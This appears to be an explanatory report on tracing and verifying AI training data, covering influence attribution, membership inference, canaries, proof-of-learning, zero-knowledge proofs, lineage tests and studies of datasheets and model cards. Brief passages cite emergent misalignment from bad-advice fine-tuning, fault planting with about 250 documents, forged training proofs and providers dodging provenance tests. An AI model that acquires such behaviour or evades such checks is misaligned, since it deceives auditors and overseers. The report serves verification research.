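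Researchers first tried this kind of tracing on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. According to *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021), Brunet and colleagues developed a way in 2019 to trace bias in embeddings to particular documents, and their predictions of how removing those documents would affect bias closely matched the results of retraining without them. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) reports that undoing the effect of bias-amplifying examples reduced bias on a word-association test, and sometimes removed it. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) reports that other researchers reweight the training examples or adjust the finished model.

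Jain and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They used TRAK to find the training examples that most reduced a model's accuracy on the groups where it performed poorly, then removed those examples and retrained the model. In their first task, a model had to tell young faces from old ones, but most of the young people in the data were women and most of the old people were men. The model therefore did poorly on old women and young men. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal.

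| Task | Worst-served group | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Young or old face | 56.7% → 75.6% | 78.0% → 81.1% |
| Blond or other hair | 45.9% → 90.0% | 82.6% → 91.1% |
| Land bird or water bird | 57.9% → 87.2% | 83.4% → 91.5% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 67.2% → 76.0% | 80.9% → 81.5% |

For the face task, the researchers removed about 10,000 examples, whereas making the groups equal in size would have meant removing 30,000. Many of the examples that TRAK flagged had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair marked as grey. The average in the table counts every group equally, so it could hide a loss in the largest groups. In a further test on four kinds of ImageNet pictures, accuracy in the worst-served group rose by 9 to 30 points, while accuracy over the entire collection fell by less than 0.3 points.

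This approach needs a small set of correctly labeled test examples, which the hiring vendor may not have. If the contract workers scored the test applications with the same sheet, a model that marks people down for career gaps will look accurate, and the method will keep the training examples that caused it to do so.

Results for language models are more mixed. Coalson and colleagues ranked training documents by their influence on toxic output. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model's uncertainty when predicting ordinary text rose by 21% and its accuracy on a language test fell by 13%. They had more success when they scored individual tokens, kept the documents, and trained the model to avoid the 2% of tokens most responsible for toxicity. This made toxic output up to ten times rarer, with little loss of fluency.

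*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) looked for the training examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment. After training on bad career advice, a model gave misaligned answers to 45% of unrelated questions. Removing the most influential 20% of examples reduced this to 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The drop to 40% is modest, probably because every example was bad advice and the remaining 80% still taught the behaviour. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect, so attribution identified influential examples that the harm ratings missed.

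Kowal and colleagues filtered a real dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Training on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% that their fastest method rated safest, the model reached the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8.

### Which models people can trace today

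The computing time depends mostly on the amount of data. Coalson and colleagues report that scoring a billion tokens with EK-FAC took 145 hours on one high-end chip, for a model with about a billion weights. If the vendor's applications average 500 tokens, scoring all 200,000 would take about 15 hours. At the same rate, scoring OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens would take about 76 years on a single chip.

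Computing influence scores with a smaller model can save time. Coalson and colleagues cut the 145 hours to 7.5 by using a model with 160 million weights and faster arithmetic, and the scores were still useful for training the larger model. But Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model usually worked less well for filtering another model's data. On two of their three datasets, some models' rankings were negatively correlated.

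A tool that needs fewer resources might also be enough. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be compared with alternatives that use the same resources, and that its distinctive use is explanation. So far the explanations are incomplete. Paulo and colleagues identified the most influential bad advice but couldn't convincingly explain why it had more effect. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

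The public can use OLMoTrace to match text from Ai2's models to their training data, and any developer that holds a model's full training data could build the same service. Tracing which data caused an output also requires access to the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of models such as Llama and Qwen, so researchers can trace the effects of data they add themselves, but not of the undisclosed data used to train the original model. For closed commercial models, only the developer has both the weights and the data. A vendor that fine-tunes such a model on the developer's servers can't calculate gradients even for its own 200,000 applications. Outsiders without the data have to rely on indirect tests such as membership inference.

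## Checking from outside who trained a model and on what

Suppose a former client of the hiring vendor has published thousands of job adverts on its website. The client suspects that the AI company trained the base model on them, and the company denies it. The client can't search the training data, so its evidence has to come from the model's behaviour, from markers it planted in the adverts beforehand, or from a proof that the company agrees to provide.

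### Was this document in the data?

Membership inference works because a model usually predicts a text a little better after training on it. The simplest test measures the model's average error on a text and treats a low error as a sign that the model trained on it. But any model can easily predict a formulaic text, such as an advert, so stronger tests compare the suspect model with reference models whose training data the tester knows.

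LiRA, one of the strongest tests, uses many reference models, some trained on the document and some not. Suppose the models that trained on an advert have an average error of 2.90 on it, the others have 2.95, and the errors in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the suspect model's error is 2.88, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = exp(−0.02² / (2 × 0.05²)) / exp(−0.07² / (2 × 0.05²)) = exp(0.9) ≈ 2.5

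An error of 2.88 is therefore about 2.5 times as likely if the model trained on the advert as if it didn't.

Researchers usually rate such tests by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unused one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The published AUCs of several early tests on language models were about 0.8, but the test sets were flawed. WikiMIA, for example, compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, so a test could score well by recognising newer topics. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could beat the published results on such sets without using the model. On better-matched documents, the early tests often did little better than guessing.

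It was unclear whether the tests were too weak or the models retained too little evidence. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, the largest with a billion weights, to run LiRA at full strength. When the models saw each document once, as is common in pre-training, the best AUC was 0.699, and the billion-weight model's was 0.553. Repetition made detection easier. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

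Later results are similar. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared documents used in training with unused ones, matched by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 tests averaged 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the documents moved some scores by up to 0.42, so a badly chosen comparison group could greatly distort the results. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) examined later training stages, using more than 2.5 million examples. The best method averaged 0.558 but reached 0.758 on general questions and answers from the first of those stages.

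The most informative experiment is by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last part of the pre-training of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B with the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. Ai2's own model served as a near-perfect reference, which no real outsider would have. Even so, the membership test's AUC was only 0.767 for new documents that the model saw once. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unused documents, the test caught 3.8% of the used ones.

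Some documents were easier to detect. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of text, they caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Papers that the model had been trained on eight times were detectable in 79% of cases, although that figure rests on only about 100 pairs.

### What a positive result is worth

A test can look fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose the client tests 1,000 adverts, of which the company used 10. The test detects 50% of the used adverts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

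| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Not used | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 55 | about 945 | 1,000 |

Only 5 of the 55 flagged adverts, or 9%, were in the data. If the company had used 500 of the 1,000, the same test would flag 250 used adverts and 25 unused ones, so 91% of the flagged adverts would be in the data. The client can't calculate this percentage without some idea of how many adverts the company used.

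This hypothetical test is much better than the real ones. At the rates Banaei and colleagues measured for documents seen once, the client would flag about ten adverts, and usually all ten would be false alarms.

### Whole collections and planted markers

Weak evidence becomes much stronger when combined across many documents. If ten adverts each gave a likelihood ratio of exp(0.9), or about 2.5, and the results were independent, the combined ratio would be exp(9), or about 8,100. Tests of whole collections, often called dataset inference, combine evidence in this way. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. When they used the publicly available earlier version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs.

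For a matched comparison, the client needs unpublished adverts that closely resemble the published ones and that the model has not trained on. Comparing old published adverts with new unpublished ones would repeat WikiMIA's mistake. The experiment also showed that training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting other papers it had never seen, and this improvement was larger than the additional effect of training on a particular paper. Without a matched comparison group, the client might only discover that the model had trained on other companies' job adverts, and adding more documents would not correct the error.

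Planted markers avoid the need to find a comparison group afterwards. Researchers call such a marker a canary or, when it protects a published work, a copyright trap. The client could use one as follows:

1. It writes 1,000 unusual sentences of the same kind, such as fictional job references.
2. It picks one at random, adds it to the adverts on its website, and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. When the company releases a model, the client measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 sentences.

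If the company never trained on the website, the planted sentence is no more likely to come first than any other, so the chance of a false accusation is 1 in 1,000. This figure comes from the client's random draw and doesn't depend on assumptions about the model or the rest of its training data. The client should deposit a hash of the full list with a third party beforehand, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing the sentence after seeing the results.

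A data watermark works on the same principle but spreads a fainter pattern over many documents. For example, the client might use a secret random key to choose between "begin" and "start" wherever either word would fit. The client later checks whether the model assigns higher probability to the words chosen with that key than to those chosen with other random keys. The watermark is harder to notice than a strange sentence, but it needs more text.

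Both methods can miss real use. A single copy of a marker may leave too little trace, and a developer who removes repeated or odd passages may delete a marker that appears on every page. Finding no signal therefore doesn't prove that the company didn't use the adverts. Markers also can't help with adverts that crawlers collected before the client added the markers.

### Text that a model can complete without having seen it

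A model can continue a long passage word for word without having been trained on an exact copy of it, although people often treat such a continuation as conclusive evidence that the passage was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Their model, with 1.6 billion weights, could complete about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens from its training data when given the first half of each. They removed every exact copy of these passages and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

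The researchers searched the data for a random selection of these passages and found near-copies of every one. A slightly different version of a famous quotation is enough to teach a model the original. When they also removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages, and most of those completions were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The result is therefore not evidence that models often reinvent complex texts.

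In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models could not have seen and created up to 2,000 garbled copies of each, replacing many tokens with random ones or switching letters between capitals and lower case. After fine-tuning on the copies, several models could reproduce the original almost perfectly, even though searching the fine-tuning data for any reasonably long stretch of it would have found nothing.

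These results make "included in the data" ambiguous. If a model reproduces one of the client's adverts, the company may have collected it from a job board that reposted it, without ever visiting the client's site. A developer could also truthfully answer "no" when asked whether its data contains an exact copy of a text that it had deliberately garbled. Liu and colleagues argue that the definition of inclusion should also consider the information used to make the data, because nobody could have produced the garbled copies without the original. A disclosure rule should at least specify whether near-copies and quotations count.

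The kind of passage a model recites also matters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment on OLMo 2 and found that the memorised text included many software licences and other boilerplate, such as a standard copyright notice. If a model recites such a notice, that is poor evidence that its developer copied any particular program.

### Replaying a training run

A developer can support its claims about how it trained a model by letting someone check the training run. If it publishes a hash of the data in advance, it can't later change the data without being detected, but the hash doesn't show that the model was trained on that data. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way to show this. The developer saves copies of the model during training (checkpoints) and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and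 compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The proposal assumed that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented forgeries that worked under different verification settings and needed a fraction of the computation of earlier ones. It concluded that the method can't be made provably secure without a better theory of how training works. Some attacks choose starting weights close to those of the finished model, and others create artificial data that push the weights in a desired direction.

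Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed these attacks with a protocol they call proof-of-training-data:

1. The developer hashes every training example and combines the hashes into one number, the seed.
2. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would change both completely, so the developer can't design the data around a convenient starting point.
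3. The verifier checks whether each checkpoint predicts the examples just before it unusually well, because a model remembers recent examples best.
4. The verifier repeats the training for any suspicious interval.

In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, steps 1 to 3 took the verifier about 1.3% of the original computing time. The protocol caught several kinds of forgery but could miss a modest amount of undisclosed data in a few intervals. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or planted faults. This is a serious gap, since Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant a fault. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, which many developers would refuse to show.

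Small additions are hard to catch partly because even honest repetitions may not match exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that rounding can make the same calculation give different results on different chips, or on the same chip with a different schedule. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 is rounded to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A verifier has to tolerate such differences, so a forger can go undetected by keeping discrepancies within the range the verifier accepts.

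The company Gensyn removed the differences by fixing the order of every calculation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat its training steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Training took about five times as long as with standard software. It involved roughly 85,000 steps, so the company wants many volunteers to check a few each. A hidden change to one step would go unnoticed until somebody repeated that step. The approach also requires publishing all the data, so it is of little use to a vendor that trains on private job applications.

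### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. For training, the developer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix the data and the weights. Software turns each training step into a long list of equations. The verifier, or a hash function standing in for it, issues random challenges that a developer with a false result would almost certainly fail. Checking takes little computation because even a sum of a billion terms, for example, needs only about 30 rounds of challenges. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every intermediate number in the calculation.

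The earliest proofs of training covered simple models. By 2025, one system could prove an update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025). More recent systems handle large language models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, in which most of the weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such a proof to a committed dataset. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the resources needed by this and other systems, including VeriLoRA, which handles models with up to 13 billion weights.

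In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the computation needed to prove a model's training by proving a test result instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the model performed. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't tailor the model to the test. An auditor could use this to compare the hiring tool's errors on older and younger applicants without seeing the model's weights, but would learn nothing about the training data from the proof.

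| Source | What the method checks | Largest model, in weights | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Declared training data, except for small additions | 124 million in the main tests | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated intervals |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any training step, by exact repetition | 1.6 billion | About 5 times ordinary training |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA fine-tuning on committed data | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step; 0.2 seconds to check the final proof |
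| Xia and colleagues, on VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning on committed data | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| Liang and colleagues | A test result of the finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |

If the vendor's fine-tuning took 12,500 steps, proving them at VeriLoRA's speeds would take 18 to 36 days on one high-end chip, compared with less than an hour for the training itself. That might be acceptable for a product that changes once a year. But at the same ratio of proving time to training time, a proof of a one-month pre-training run would take 83 years on the same hardware.

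The supermarket would also need evidence that the model answering its requests is the one in the proof. Xia and colleagues report that one system took more than 13 minutes to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. They also list a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a larger model, but that claim comes from the company's blog.

### Which model it descends from

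Model lineage tests check whether one model was made from another. They could show, for example, that the hiring tool runs on a different base model from the one named in the vendor's contract.

A tester who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, whereas two models trained from different random starting points have almost unrelated weights. Someone who wants to hide the connection can reorder the model's internal units, which changes the files but not the answers, so a careful tester has to match up the units first.

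More often, the suspect model is available only through a website or an app. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ask two models the same questions and check whether their outputs agree more than those of unrelated models. They tested this on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. The test found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the links it reported were real. Because of the same base-rate problem, a regulator who screened thousands of mostly unrelated models would get a larger share of false alarms.

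*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data to test where a model came from. Developers shuffle their training examples, and the later ones leave stronger traces in the finished model. A developer who knows the order can check whether a suspect model shows the same pattern. Because the shuffle is random, a model trained independently would match it only by chance, so the test has a known rate of false alarms. The developer doesn't have to change its own model in advance, for example by making it memorise a secret string.

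Further training weakens these traces but doesn't necessarily remove them. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents from early in the repeated stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of that stage. But the official training that turned the model into an assistant preserved 89% of the average remaining effect. These figures are for individual documents, so they are only a rough guide to how long signs of a base model last.

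Deliberate evasion may be a bigger problem. *Stemma* (2026) needs only a suspect model's written replies, but it assumes that the provider won't recognise the test questions and alter the answers. A firm hiding its base model might well try this.

Distillation is harder to establish because the student model can have entirely different weights from its teacher. Similar answers are weak evidence, since both models may have learned from the same web pages, including pages that contain the teacher's answers. The error rates for derived models can't be assumed to hold for distillation. Shen and colleagues suggest that developers watermark their models' outputs so that they can look for the watermark in a competitor's model. Even if they find it, the competitor may have picked up the outputs from the web by accident.

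### What each kind of access can establish

The table ranks the claims by the access they require, and within each level from the firmest to the weakest.

| Access | Claims that an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Written answers only | The model descends from a known model, if the provider doesn't evade the test; its training data contained a long, unusual passage or a close copy of it |
| The probabilities a model gives to each token, through its interface or from its weights | The data included a randomly chosen marker; the data included a large collection, if there are matched unused documents; the data included one particular document, which is rarely certain unless the document was repeated many times |
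| The full weights of both models | One model was fine-tuned from the other |
| The developer's cooperation | A committed model passes a test chosen by the auditor; the declared data produced a particular training step; the developer used no other data, which requires checking the entire run |
| None of these is enough | People consented to the use of their data; the labellers followed a particular scoring sheet |

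The rejected applicant lacks even the first level of access, because she received only a decision. The supermarket can submit test CVs, but the tool returns only a score from one to five, not text or probabilities. The vendor would therefore have to start most of these tests, and its contract with the AI company determines how much of the base model it can examine.

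## Studies of developers and users who are given documentation

The supermarket can't run most of the tests that would check the vendor's claims, so its staff would have to judge the hiring tool from the vendor's documentation. This helps the applicant only if readers notice problems in the training data and act on them. Researchers have studied whether engineers and ordinary users do this, mostly in short experiments.

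### Engineers with and without a datasheet

The most direct test of datasheets is a small experiment in Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd asked 23 people who work with machine learning, eight of them students, to plan a project for a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software that would find faces in its security footage and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. All participants received a project description and 171 sample photographs, which Boyd had selected so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Everyone had about 25 minutes to explore the material while thinking aloud.

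Boyd counted a participant as noticing an ethical problem when they first raised one in connection with the task. Calling face recognition "scary" counted, but mentioning a troubling use of it without objecting did not. In an interview afterwards, Boyd began with neutral questions, such as what other data the participant would want, and ended by asking directly about ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first raised an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
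|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, during the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The participant who never raised a problem was the only one who didn't read the datasheet. The result favours datasheets but could easily be luck. If the same 11 people would have spoken up with or without a datasheet, random assignment would have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Boyd would have needed about 40 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of this size.

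The problems were also fairly easy to notice. According to Boyd's datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people pictured had not necessarily consented. The sessions took place in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news. A less obvious problem, such as a scoring sheet that deducts a point for career gaps, would be harder to spot.

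A simple question also prompted people to raise problems, since everyone without a datasheet had raised at least one by the end of the interview. Boyd suggests that organisations could ask engineers about ethical issues from time to time, which would take much less work than writing a datasheet.

Even an unhelpful answer in a datasheet can make a reader think. One engineer joked that much of the document was irrelevant, but then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed how the dataset's use might affect the people in it. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

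Few participants decided what to do about a problem until Boyd asked them. Many then proposed changing the mix of faces, but some wanted it to match the shops' customers, while others preferred equal numbers from each group or the proportions in the American population. Two considered darkening the photographs of light-skinned people, though one soon dropped the idea. All four who suggested finding another dataset had received the datasheet, but the one who considered stopping the project had not.

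Nobody in the experiment trained a model, so it can't show whether datasheets lead to fairer models. The experiment also had no manager or deadline, either of which might discourage an engineer from pressing an objection. One participant told Boyd, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

### Practitioners who have to write the documentation

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied the people who create datasets. The researchers asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after.

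The practitioners found documentation useful for tasks such as finding datasets and helping new colleagues. But they thought mainly about whether the company had approved a dataset for a particular use, and less about whether anyone should use it or what might go wrong. Although several of the questions concern fairness and privacy, the practitioners did not connect them with responsible AI, the industry's term for developing AI fairly and safely. They also had trouble imagining what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. When they couldn't answer a question, they usually didn't ask anyone for help.

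Heger and colleagues stress that their study was not an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants all the questions in one Word document, without Gebru and colleagues' guidance on when to answer each one. People who answer everything at the end are probably more likely to treat the exercise as paperwork. But a small vendor with a customer waiting might well leave all the questions until the end too.

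The practitioners wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible, which Gebru and colleagues oppose. A program can count the vendor's job applications, but a person has to explain why the scoring sheet penalises career gaps.

### Four ways in which documentation might help

Winecoff and Bogen's *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, including those by Boyd and by Heger and colleagues. It identifies four ways documentation is supposed to improve how organisations develop and oversee AI.

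| Aim | How it is supposed to work | What the studies found | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | People learn the limits of a dataset or model before they build on it | Many public model cards omit limitations and unsuitable uses, and some give the wrong licence | Writers in a hurry leave questions blank or copy text about other systems |
| Collaboration | Different teams start from the same facts | Practitioners often skim a document and then arrange a meeting | A firm that uses another company's model may have nobody to ask |
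| Reflection | Questions about harm make writers and readers think about it | Engineers with a datasheet raised more problems unprompted, but engineers in both groups struggled to make concrete plans | Practitioners often care more about compliance, so they may miss problems that no policy covers |
| Good practice | Having to justify choices makes people work more carefully, and records help auditors | The support comes largely from proposals and practitioners' opinions | Documentation counts for little in promotions |

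Reflection seems to work best when people do more than fill in a form. In one study, Wikipedia communities used a toolkit to discuss what different people wanted from an AI system and which trade-offs they would accept. According to Winecoff and Bogen, these discussions led to better-informed decisions about the system's design and use.

Winecoff and Bogen found little evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes. Only eight of the 37 frameworks came with any empirical evidence. Most of the others had just a form filled in for an example dataset or model, which shows that the form can be completed but not that it helps anyone. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance instead of searching systematically, and they acknowledge that other researchers might have reached different conclusions from the same material.

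Their review suggests that incentives are a large part of the problem, because the people who write documentation often don't benefit from it. The labelling firm, for example, would gain little by explaining its scoring sheet to the supermarket's staff, whom it will never meet.

### What developers write in model cards, and whether cards attract users

*What's documented in AI?* counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found model cards for 32,111 of them, or 42.8%. A figure caption in the paper gives the same percentage, but the text gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The table shows how often developers had filled in each section of the cards.

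| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The share of cards with a completed training section overstates how much readers can learn about the data. Only 32.7% of those sections described the data, while others covered technical settings or the training procedure. So about 24% of the cards, or 10% of all the models, described the training data in that section. About 30% of the completed limitations sections, or 5% of the cards, mentioned limitations of the data, such as bias or poor coverage. These figures are rough because the researchers used software to identify sections and topics.

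When developers did report test results, they usually gave one overall score, which can hide poor results for particular groups. About 85% of the statements in the environmental impact section came from model-building tools that generate part of the card automatically.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a newer but much smaller study, had different results. It examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses for the model, and about 20% discussed how to interpret its workings. This doesn't necessarily mean documentation has improved since 2022, because the two studies selected cards and defined categories differently.

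The 2022 census also included a trial of whether better cards attract more users. A Hugging Face employee and co-author wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. Each took about 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

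Downloads rose by 29.0% (margin of error 10.6% to 47.5%) for the 16 models in the second batch, while the control group showed no significant change. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, compared with 2.4% in the control group. The "moderate" increase the paper reports therefore comes entirely from the second batch.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The results could also have differed by chance.

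Downloads are a poor measure of whether a model card works. A card that clearly explains a model's faults should deter some people from downloading the model, which would count as a failure in this trial. The trial also did not record what people did with the models they downloaded.

### What ordinary users notice about training data

Job applicants and shop managers usually know less about machine learning than Boyd's participants did. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, that tested whether such people recognise skewed data. Participants saw pictures supposedly used to train an AI system to recognise emotions from faces, then rated whether the system treated all racial groups equally.

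Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments that showed participants different versions of training data. In the first, the happy faces were white and the sad ones Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces. The third used both of these versions, their opposites (happy Black and sad white faces, or only Black faces) and a balanced set, and recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants.

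Most participants reported no bias in any of the experiments. They were much more likely to notice bias when the system made more mistakes on Black faces. Black participants noticed it more than white participants did, mainly when all the unhappy faces were Black. A company that relies on customers to find problems in its data may therefore depend on the people portrayed badly in the data.

The wording of the question may have lowered the numbers, because someone could notice that every face was white and still assume that the system would work equally well for everyone. Whether people missed the skew in the data or did not understand its consequences, showing them the pictures was not enough to warn them.

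People are much better at spotting wrong labels, at least when the mistakes are obvious. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of labelled faces. Half the participants saw only correct labels, while the other half saw a sample in which only 50% were correct, with some smiling people labelled "sad". On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the labels' accuracy at 6.1 and the second at 1.8.

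Some participants then saw the system classify four new faces. In the biased version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong. The table shows how participants' confidence in the system's competence, measured on the same scale, varied with how credible they found the training data.

| What participants saw of the system's performance | Data seemed less credible | Data seemed more credible |
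|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.37 | 5.62 |
| All four faces classified correctly | 4.61 | 5.75 |
| Only the white faces classified correctly | 3.53 | 3.66 |

Accurate labels did almost nothing to restore participants' confidence in a system they had seen fail on Black faces. The labels still raised participants' willingness to follow the system's judgement by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, because participants found the data more credible. Chen and Sundar warn that this could encourage people to rely on a system despite obvious errors.

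The experiment did not use a real AI system, and participants reported on a questionnaire how willing they were to follow the system's advice. About 80% of the participants were white, so most had not seen the system fail on people like themselves.

Information about diversity can have a similar effect. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity among the people in the data or the workers who labelled it were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. If the hiring vendor advertised a diverse team of contract workers, customers might trust its tool more, even though the workers all followed the same faulty scoring sheet.

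### Whether people choose better systems

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that compares the claims in a language model's answers about research papers with the evidence in those papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used this interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change. The study examined the sources of individual answers, not training data.

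*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 330 people made 30 decisions about skin cancer, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and their choices affected their pay. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%.

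Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score from an earlier test. The score was useful but missed some bad systems, since a third of them had done well on the test despite poor training data. The last group also saw the quality of the training data. The table shows how often people who delegated a decision chose a bad system.

| Bad systems among the ten | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
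|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | Not tested |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 7.7% |

Participants made good use of the accuracy score. When six systems were bad, two of them had high scores, so a random choice among the six high-scoring systems would be bad 33% of the time. Participants chose a bad system 34.6% of the time. When nine systems were bad, a random choice among the high-scoring systems would be bad 75% of the time, and information about data quality made a large difference.

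Even with full information, people delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They earned almost a fifth less than they would have by always delegating to it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence and a wish to stay in control may explain this reluctance.

This is the best evidence here that information about training data can change what people do, but only 30 people saw the data-quality ratings, and the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers explained what data quality meant, checked that participants understood, and correctly labelled every system's data as high or low quality. The supermarket's manager would have only the vendor's own account of its 200,000 applications and would have to rate the data without help.

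## What companies disclose, by law and by choice

A manager who must judge the vendor's data alone might look for documents that developers must publish by law. The European Union and California both have such laws, and researchers have begun to check what developers publish under them.

### The European summary and the rules for high-risk systems

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to do this for models released before that date. The summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and reducing bias is at most a side effect.

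Providers have to use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe a six-page form with three parts:

- General information: the provider, the model, any model it descends from, and the kinds and rough amounts of data.
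- Sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
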